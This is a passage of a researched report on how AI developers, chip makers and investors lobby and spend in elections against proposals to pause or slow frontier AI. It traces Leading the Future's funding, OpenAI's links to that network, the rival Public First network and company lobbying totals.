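# How AI companies campaign against pausing or slowing AI development

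## What a slowdown would mean, and how companies can campaign against one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, called developers here, train these models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips the industry uses, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz have invested heavily in AI companies. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some of the developers' own staff have proposed halting or slowing frontier AI development because they fear AI systems will escape human control before anyone knows how to prevent it. Developers, chip makers and investors have opposed many of these proposals, and a lot of milder regulation, through lobbying, election spending,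 advertising and public argument. The industry split in September 2026, when the heads of four developers endorsed a slower pace.

### What each kind of proposal would stop

"Slowing AI down" covers measures that would stop quite different things, and a company can consistently favour one while fighting another.

A pause is a halt to training or releasing frontier models, either for a set time or until some condition holds. Models already on sale stay on sale, and most AI research carries on. Senator Bernie Sanders said in September 2026 that he would introduce legislation for one, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Some developers also used to promise conditional pauses of their own, to take effect if their systems approached danger thresholds that they had specified. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as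 capabilities grow* (2026) gives the verdict of a review panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped those promises. (The institute is a party to the dispute, since it organised the two best-known public appeals for a halt.)

A ban on superintelligence would forbid less and last much longer. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Developers could keep improving ordinary products under such a ban, and how much it would stop today depends on how close one thinks superintelligence is. When the idea drew wide support in late 2025, the blogger thezvi argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that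 no reasonable version would much affect AI development over the next few years. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, because AI now helps to build its own successors. If he is right, the same ban would affect development much sooner than thezvi expected.

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work keeps up, without stopping. The fullest plan is in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which has three steps:

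1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because the law makes it hard for companies to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones, with verification as the obvious problem.

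Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had made a more modest request in a statement also called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signing the statement committed them to little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who doubted the whole effort, including a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking.

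Pacing is also the hardest kind of slowdown to observe, because nobody outside a company can see how fast it would otherwise have gone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, for example, that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Approval before release works more like the licensing of medicines. A developer may train any model, but may not sell or publish it until a regulator or testing body has approved it. In the meantime the company could still use the model internally, including for AI research, unless the rules also covered that. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reported that by August 2026 there was no formal agreement to slow down, but the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them, modeled on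 the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Positions on approval have changed a lot in a short time. In 2023 Altman urged Congress to adopt federal licensing, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

Some proposals would halt data-centre construction. This would slow frontier AI after a delay, because training and running the models takes more and more computing power. It would not affect existing data centres or stop algorithms from improving, and it would also restrict ordinary cloud computing. Many supporters of a halt care about electricity bills or water and have no opinion on superintelligence. Companies that oppose one may likewise be protecting their construction plans rather than campaigning against an AI slowdown.

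Transparency rules do not directly slow AI development. They require developers, for example, to publish how they test for dangerous capabilities or to report serious incidents. In January 2026, Amodei was still describing such legislation as "the right place to start", in remarks reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). Complying with these rules takes staff time, and the information they reveal may later give a government grounds to intervene. But even their sponsors do not treat them as a way to slow development. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety urged developers to coordinate on pacing, which they called "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

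### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

Two public appeals set the terms of the argument. The first, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was an open letter published in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange one quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm done by AI. It said that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

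Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the text did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. The number of signatures eventually passed 31,000.

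Developers mostly responded politely without endorsing the letter. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called its spirit good but would not commit to a pause. Asked why he could not simply email his engineers to stop, he replied that others would carry on and that "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved", according to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023). He favoured regulation but did not specify what kind. Microsoft declined to comment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn it was helpful that people were beginning to debate approaches to safety, and referred him to an old blog post. Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training a new version of GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE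 (2023).

Others were blunter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng held an online discussion titled "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which VentureBeat covered. Ng had already called the moratorium a "terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it, which he considered anti-competitive. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told an Australian newspaper that a pause "will simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). Some critics of the industry also disliked the letter. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, suspected that it would feed hype about AI and help the companies it was supposed to restrain.

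No major developer paused. O'Brien (2025) recalled in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that Musk, the best-known signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, later said in Semafor's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted to make people feel safe discussing one. The letter did rather well by that measure, though Tegmark gave this account of his aim six months after the letter came out.

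On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". It sets no time limit, names no model as a threshold, and does not specify who would judge whether the conditions are met. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading is generous, since the statement explicitly calls for a prohibition.

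The organisers sought support well beyond computer science. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Susan Rice from the Obama administration, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. About 32,000 people had signed when thezvi wrote about it, and the institute later listed 134,015.

Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting any of them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because each felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going", and he hoped that stigma would eventually push the US government to act. Some of their employees did sign, and the Future of Life Institute counted researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among its supporters.

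### Positions in December 2026

Eleven months after the statement came out, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed pacing within a single day. None of them endorsed a ban, and Amodei wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving it in the hands of a few companies. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should set its own safe pace, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote,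 their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules to suit themselves. The companies in favour had still not settled what would trigger a slowdown. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested coordinating around perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026). In December, *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (Euronews, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed on how to measure it and on when to slow down.

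### The legal means of influence in the United States

American law regulates each channel of political influence separately, so how much outsiders can learn about a company's campaign depends on the channel it uses.

Lobbying is the most familiar method. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than a set amount on lobbying in a quarter ($16,000 as of 2025). An outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500. Both must then file quarterly reports. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that AI came to dominate such lobbying in 2025, displacing older fights over social media and privacy. Companies also pay dues to trade associations, which lobby on behalf of a whole industry. A company can let its association oppose a bill while the company itself stays quiet or sounds friendlier.

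Under federal law, companies may not give money to candidates for federal office, but they may give any amount to a super PAC. A super PAC is a committee that spends on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It reports its advertisements for or against a candidate to the Federal Election Commission as independent expenditures. A 501(c)(4) group is a non-profit that may campaign on issues without limit, and on elections as long as they are not its main activity. Executives can also give their own money, up to $3,500 per candidate per election in the 2025–26 cycle and any amount to a super PAC.

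Companies can also write to regulators. When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone may send comments, and the lobbying law does not count those comments as lobbying.

| Channel | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered lobbying | Client, lobbyists' names, issues and bills, the chambers and agencies they contacted, total spending to the nearest $10,000 | Which side the client took, which officials its lobbyists met, spending on each bill, most advertising that urges voters to contact Congress |
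| Trade associations | The same quarterly reports, in the association's name; members that both help fund and help direct the lobbying | Most members' dues, and which member pushed for a given position |
| Super PACs | Donors of more than $200 a year; all spending, with large advertising purchases reported within 24 or 48 hours | The people behind a donor that is itself a non-profit or a shell company; until after the vote, donors who give in the last weeks |
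| 501(c)(4) groups | A yearly tax return with total income, senior salaries and grants to other groups; election spending | Nearly all donors, except those who gave to pay for election spending |
| Comments to agencies | Usually the full text and the sender's name | Who paid for the comment or drafted it; informal talks beforehand |
| Executives' donations | Name, occupation and employer, for gifts above $200 to candidates, parties and PACs | Whether the gift serves the company's interests or the donor's own; gifts to 501(c)(4) groups |

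These gaps compound when a company gives to a 501(c)(4) group that then gives to a super PAC, because the election filings name the group but usually not the company. A non-profit can also file its tax return more than ten months after its financial year closes, so money it spent on the November 2026 elections may not show up in a return until late 2027. Each state also has its own rules for lobbying and elections, some of them much looser than the federal rules described above, and states have passed some of the most important American laws on frontier AI.

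### Preemption

That is why so much of the campaigning concerns preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can cancel state rules. A president cannot do so by executive order alone, but can tell the Justice Department to sue states and tell agencies to pressure them.

The attempts so far have used both routes. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which would have stopped state laws, not AI development. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported the idea, but the Senate removed it, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That December lawmakers refused to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill, and the White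 House returned to a draft executive order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). President Trump issued the order the same month. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that federal agencies had missed several of its deadlines by April 2026.

Whether preempting state laws favours faster development depends on what replaces them. A demanding national standard could slow developers more than any single state does, but if nothing replaces the state laws, some developers would no longer face any binding rules. A company that asks for "one national framework" could mean either.

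### The European Union's register

Companies seek influence in Brussels mainly through meetings, position papers and trade associations, and there is no equivalent of the super PAC. The main source on this lobbying is the Transparency Register, which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run jointly. No statute compels companies to join, but unregistered lobbyists cannot meet commissioners or senior Commission officials, or get a long-term pass to the Parliament. A registered company publishes a yearly estimate of its lobbying costs, given as a range, along with the number of people who work on lobbying, the EU laws it is trying to influence, and the associations it belongs to. Commissioners and members of the Parliament separately publish many of their meetings, so a reader can often see who met whom and when, which is more than the American system shows. The EU system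 is weaker in other respects, because companies estimate their own costs, nobody routinely audits the figures, and the main penalty for a false entry is removal from the register. As in Washington, companies do not have to publish what they say in meetings.

### Why the target is hard to identify

Very few of these campaigns explicitly oppose a pause. The super PAC network Leading the Future is typical. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. In its announcement, it promised to fight policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, which could cover a training moratorium, a reporting rule or a tax. Its two leaders came closer to naming a slowdown when they told the *Wall Street Journal* of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" (quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez).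 But in the same sentence they complained of a "patchwork of regulation", which is an objection to state laws of any kind.

Opposition to a slowdown usually has to be inferred from opposition to something else, and some inferences are much safer than others. Zuckerberg and Huang explicitly rejected a coordinated slowdown, so no inference is needed. A company that lobbies against mandatory approval before release is resisting a measure that would delay its products, whatever reasons it gives. Opposition to a transparency rule is much weaker evidence, since the company may object to the paperwork, to a particular definition, or to having fifty versions of the same law. Lobbying reports seldom settle the question, because they list the bill but not whether the company supported or opposed it.

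The inference can also fail in the other direction. Altman endorsed pacing in September 2026, a year after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future. The two facts do not strictly contradict each other, because Brockman gave his own money and not OpenAI's, but someone who knew only one of them would misjudge the company.

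## The organisations and the money

Four people supplied nearly all the money that Leading the Future has reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave two-thirds of it, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the rest.

### Leading the Future and its committees

Leading the Future is both a super PAC and the name of the network around it. The super PAC collects donations and passes them to sister committees, which buy the advertising. Think Big works in Democratic races, and American Mission backs Republicans. Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October 2026, backs candidates who favour data centres. A 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, campaigns on issues. Political operatives Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network.

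*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the design to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted to regulate crypto, and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its first report to the Federal Election Commission, lists $50.1 million in contributions between August and December 2025. A company belonging to Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August, and the report attributes half to Andreessen and half to Horowitz. The Brockmans gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. The remaining $100,000 came from a business listed as Perplex AI Inc. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026, according to the committee's next report.

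Other known donors gave much less. Ronald Conway, who founded the investment firm SV Angel, gave $500,000 directly to Think Big. The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, in a summary taken from Wikipedia, also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, but he does not appear in Leading the Future's own reports up to March 2026. He may have given to Build American AI or to American Mission, which took in $250,000 from outside the network.

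| Group | Role | Reported gifts from outside the network | Independent expenditures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Collects money and funds the others | $75.1 million | None |
| Think Big | Democratic races | $500,000 | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | Republican races | $250,000 | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Candidates who favour data centres | None so far | $2.5 million |
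| Build American AI | Issue campaigns | Not public | Not applicable |

Most of these figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks industry money in elections. It counts $37.6 million of independent expenditures by the network in 50 races. Half of that supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining 22% opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

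Some of the money is harder to follow. Leading the Future gave $3 million in March 2026 to American Mission Florida, a state committee whose spending the federal records do not cover. Citation Needed describes Building the Future as drawing on the same core backers as the other committees, but on 1 December 2026 Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still showed no receipts for it. By then, Building the Future had spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina.

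Build American AI is the least visible part of the network. Before the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Build American AI and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption in 2025. But Leading the Future's report for that year shows only a $500,000 donation to Build American AI and no advertising of its own, and its report for the next quarter shows no further donation. If the campaign did cost $10 million, undisclosed donors paid for nearly all of it.

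### From a donation to an advertisement

Tracing one donation shows how much the filings reveal, and when. Suppose a New York voter saw an advertisement against Bores in June 2026 and wanted to know who paid for it.

| Step | Date | Amount | Filing that reveals it | Date of filing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greg Brockman gives to Leading the Future | 12 September 2025 | $12.5 million | Leading the Future's year-end report | 30 January 2026 |
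| Leading the Future gives to Think Big | April–June 2026 | $10 million | Leading the Future's second-quarter report | July 2026 |
| Think Big buys advertising against Bores | 8–9 June 2026 | $275,667 | Think Big's rapid report of independent expenditures | 10 June 2026 |
| The contractor pays for production and airtime | Unknown | Unknown | None | Never |

The voter would have learned of the purchase almost at once. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists the candidate, the amounts for digital, cable and television advertising, and the payee, Lantern Production Consultants of Sparks, Nevada. Vlasto signed it, certifying under penalty of perjury that Think Big had not coordinated with any candidate. The report puts Think Big's spending on the race at $6.47 million by then. It does not list donors, so the voter would have had to find Leading the Future in Think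 Big's other filings and then look up Leading the Future's own donors. The transfer became public in July, after Bores had lost the primary, when Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported it from Leading the Future's quarterly filing.

No one can show that Brockman's money bought this advertisement. Think Big had received $10 million from Leading the Future before April, and a committee does not separate its money by donor. An earlier purchase allows a closer estimate. In mid-February, Think Big (2026) reported spending $124,722 on digital advertising against Bores. By then it had received $5 million from Leading the Future and $500,000 from Conway, since the next transfer came on 24 February. Half of Leading the Future's contributions in 2025 came from the Brockmans. If the money mixed evenly, about 45 cents of each dollar spent on those advertisements came from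 the Brockmans, 45 cents from Andreessen and Horowitz, and nine cents from Conway.

Think Big's filing also traces the money only as far as the contractor, and does not show who made the advertisements or which stations carried them. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that works on election law, filed a complaint with the FEC accusing Think Big and American Mission of routing payments through shell companies to hide how they spend their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. The practice conceals the network's suppliers but does not affect whether its donors are public.

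### Why the published totals disagree

Leading the Future launched with an announced $100 million. The Campaign Legal Center's May complaint put the network's funding at over $125 million, a figure that the network had announced for 2025, and the Wikipedia summary gives more than $140 million. FEC receipts came to only $50.3 million by the end of 2025 and, according to Transformer, $75.54 million by 31 March 2026. (That last figure includes about $436,000 in bank interest, which is why Citation Needed's count of contributions is $75.1 million.)

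Some of the gap between the money announced and the money reported consists of pledges. A super PAC can announce a donation when the donor agrees to give, but reports it when the money arrives. The launch announcement included Andreessen and Horowitz's second $25 million, which reached the committee almost six months later, too late to appear in the 2025 filing.

Known gifts made directly to affiliates total only $750,000, so they explain very little. Affiliates matter more because money transferred to them can be counted twice. Citation Needed gives the network's combined total as $80.8 million, including $5.5 million for Think Big. Conway gave $500,000 of that, and the other $5 million matches Leading the Future's first transfer, so the total apparently counts that money twice. The problem is larger in later figures. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists $25.03 million raised by mid-October,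 of which $24.5 million came from Leading the Future. Adding this to the parent committee's receipts would give a network total of about $100 million, about a quarter of which would be double counting.

FEC records show about $76 million from outside donors, without double counting. That total roughly matches the network's spending and remaining cash. According to Bot Mutiny, the network reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election, which leaves $42 million to account for. Independent expenditures of $37.6 million, the $3.5 million that went to Build American AI and the Florida committee, and overheads make up roughly that amount. The match is only approximate because the figures' dates differ by some weeks, but it leaves little room for a large donation that the trackers missed.

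The documented total of $76 million is still about $50 million short of the $125 million the network announced. Either the donors have not yet paid the difference, or they gave it to Build American AI or to state committees. Federal election filings don't show which, though Build American AI's tax returns should eventually narrow the possibilities. It is safer to treat the $125 million as the network's own claim, since outsiders can confirm only $76 million.

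Three other figures also measure different things, and none measures spending against an AI slowdown. The figure in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) is cash on hand in April 2026, which happened to be close to the total raised in 2025. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, but this includes money from Anthropic, which funds Leading the Future's opponents. Quartz (2026) reports that the industry had "committed" at least $265 million through super PACs, but "committed" covers pledges as well as payments.

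### OpenAI's link to Leading the Future

OpenAI denies having given the network anything. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and said OpenAI does not direct the group's activities or "have visibility into their operations". The statement does not mention donations to 501(c)(4) groups, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had ruled those out in a staff memo earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. Lehane told Gold that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending.

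The FEC filings are consistent with this. They list the Brockmans as individual donors, whereas Andreessen and Horowitz's money came through their firm's own company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* notes that the Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. That suggests the couple have their own political programme, although good relations with the White House are useful to OpenAI too.

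The doubts mostly concern Lehane. Transformer reports that he was one of the people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also believe that he picked Vlasto to help run Leading the Future, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI says that the network's founders consulted Lehane in 2025 and that he is not currently involved. He has since said publicly that he dislikes some of the network's tactics.

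Representatives of the network have given conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI funds it. In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who heads Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

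These statements may conflict less than they seem. Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds his group, and its 2025 report confirms a $500,000 donation. Brockman's money could have reached Build American AI through Leading the Future even though he never gave to it directly, and Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. But this is a charitable reading of "corporate funders", and nobody outside the network can check it.

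OpenAI's policy chief helped to set up Leading the Future, and the household of OpenAI's president supplied a third of the money. No filing shows the company itself paying, and no published document shows it giving instructions. Its statement that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" is still rather incomplete, because it leaves out both executives' involvement at the start. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, goes further than the public evidence supports by calling OpenAI's account a lie and Leading the Future "the brainchild of Chris Lehane".

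In spring 2026 OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety, and Build American AI endorsed it shortly afterwards, once the bill had passed. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against its sponsor. Transformer reads this as a shift towards OpenAI and away from Andreessen Horowitz, which has long argued against state AI laws. The network could equally have been accepting laws that it could no longer stop.

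### Meta's super PACs and the trade associations

Meta has mostly stayed out of these networks and built its own. In August and September 2025 it set up one super PAC for California's state elections, called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and another for state elections elsewhere, the American Technology Excellence Project. By early 2026 it had committed about $65 million to these and related committees. Most money for state elections isn't reported to the FEC, so totals based on federal records leave out much of it. The Tech Oversight Project's *How Big Tech Is Subverting the Will of the People* cites "more than $190 million" in super PAC money. That figure may come from adding Meta's $65 million to the $125 million that Leading the Future announced.

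The trade associations NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association lobby on technology regulation generally, and Google and Meta belong to both. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, focuses more closely on AI. According to Transformer, it opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The firm's partners were also funding another group that ended up endorsing these laws.

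### Registered lobbying

Older and larger companies still dominate registered federal lobbying.

| Company | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10 million | $4.1 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | $2.6 million | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
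| Anthropic | about $3 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | about $3 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |

The 2025 totals for the four largest spenders in the table come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. The Tech Oversight Project published the figures for the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, and from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. The Financial Times, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, puts Google's spending at about $6.5 million for the first half of 2026. That is over $1 million less than the table implies, possibly because it leaves out some of Alphabet's other lobbying.

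Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. That was barely more than the $5.8 million it spent in the same quarter a year earlier, a figure reported in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). In the second quarter alone, Meta spent more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of the year. Spending by developers that concentrate on AI is growing much faster, from a low base. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a further spike in the third quarter.

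These totals cover all of a company's lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Nvidia lobbied on export controls, which limit where it may sell its chips. Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety, and Anthropic on AI legislation and its dispute with the Pentagon. Some of this lobbying is unrelated to the pace of AI development, and some of Anthropic's may favour tighter rules. The totals are therefore an upper limit on what a company could have spent lobbying against a slowdown, and the real amount is probably far lower.

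Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* counts 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the table during the second quarter of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work across all clients in 2025. The six companies spent about $60 million on registered lobbying that year, less than Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future in six months.

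### Public First and Anthropic's donations

The main network on the other side, Public First, launched some months after Leading the Future to counter it. It supports stricter regulation of AI, a much weaker demand than a pause. Its structure is nearly the same as its rival's. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, works with three super PACs: Public First, which is bipartisan; Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats; and Defending Our Values PAC, which focuses on Republicans.

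Public First also depends on a few wealthy people from one part of the industry. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $3.41 million in contributions for the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic employees gave all but about $255,000 of it. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, another employee gave almost as much, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike gave $400,000. Almost all the rest came from one Google DeepMind employee, who gave $250,000, and one OpenAI employee, who gave $5,000. Public First transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

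Axios reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC received far more, nearly $10 million, from Public First Action in the same quarter. So about three-quarters of what the two groups gave it came from an organisation that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's super PACs are more transparent about their donors, since nearly all the money they report can be traced to named people. But if the Campaign Legal Center's complaint is right, they are less transparent about the contractors they pay.

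Public First has much less money in reserve. At the end of June its three super PACs held about $2.1 million between them, while Leading the Future alone held $31.5 million. Guardrails Alliance, a separate super PAC backed by technology workers that also wants strict AI regulation, had nearly $400,000. But Public First concentrated its spending on the race involving Bores. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Think Big spent about $8.2 million of that opposing him, so Public First must have spent about $13 million supporting him, more than his opponents spent.

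Anthropic also donates as a company, which OpenAI says it does not do. It gave $20 million to Public First Action early in 2026. According to Sledge, Anthropic prohibits the group from spending its money on election campaigning. Yet Public First Action sent almost $10 million to a super PAC in one quarter. Both can be true if other donors supplied the $10 million, or if the condition covers only some of Anthropic's gifts, but the group's public filings do not show which. Even if Public First Action followed the condition strictly, the effect would be limited, because using Anthropic's money for staff and issue campaigns leaves more of its other donations for elections.

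## The case against slowing down, as its advocates make it

The donors and executives who oppose a slowdown argue mainly that delay would lead to lost lives and slower growth, that companies can pace themselves, that nobody could enforce a halt, that a coordinated slowdown would be a cartel, and that China would take the lead. They also argue that companies have every right to campaign on the subject.

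Marc Andreessen made most of this case in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, when he was running Andreessen Horowitz and sat on Meta's board. The other main speakers were responding to the plan that Amodei published on 12 September 2026. Zuckerberg ran Meta, and Trump was president. David Sacks had been the White House AI and crypto czar until March and by then chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Jensen Huang ran Nvidia at the time. He resigned in November over a scandal in his private life, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, stood in until the board reinstated him on 23 November, as Dotson reported in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

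### Delay costs lives and growth

Andreessen makes the case most bluntly in his manifesto: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

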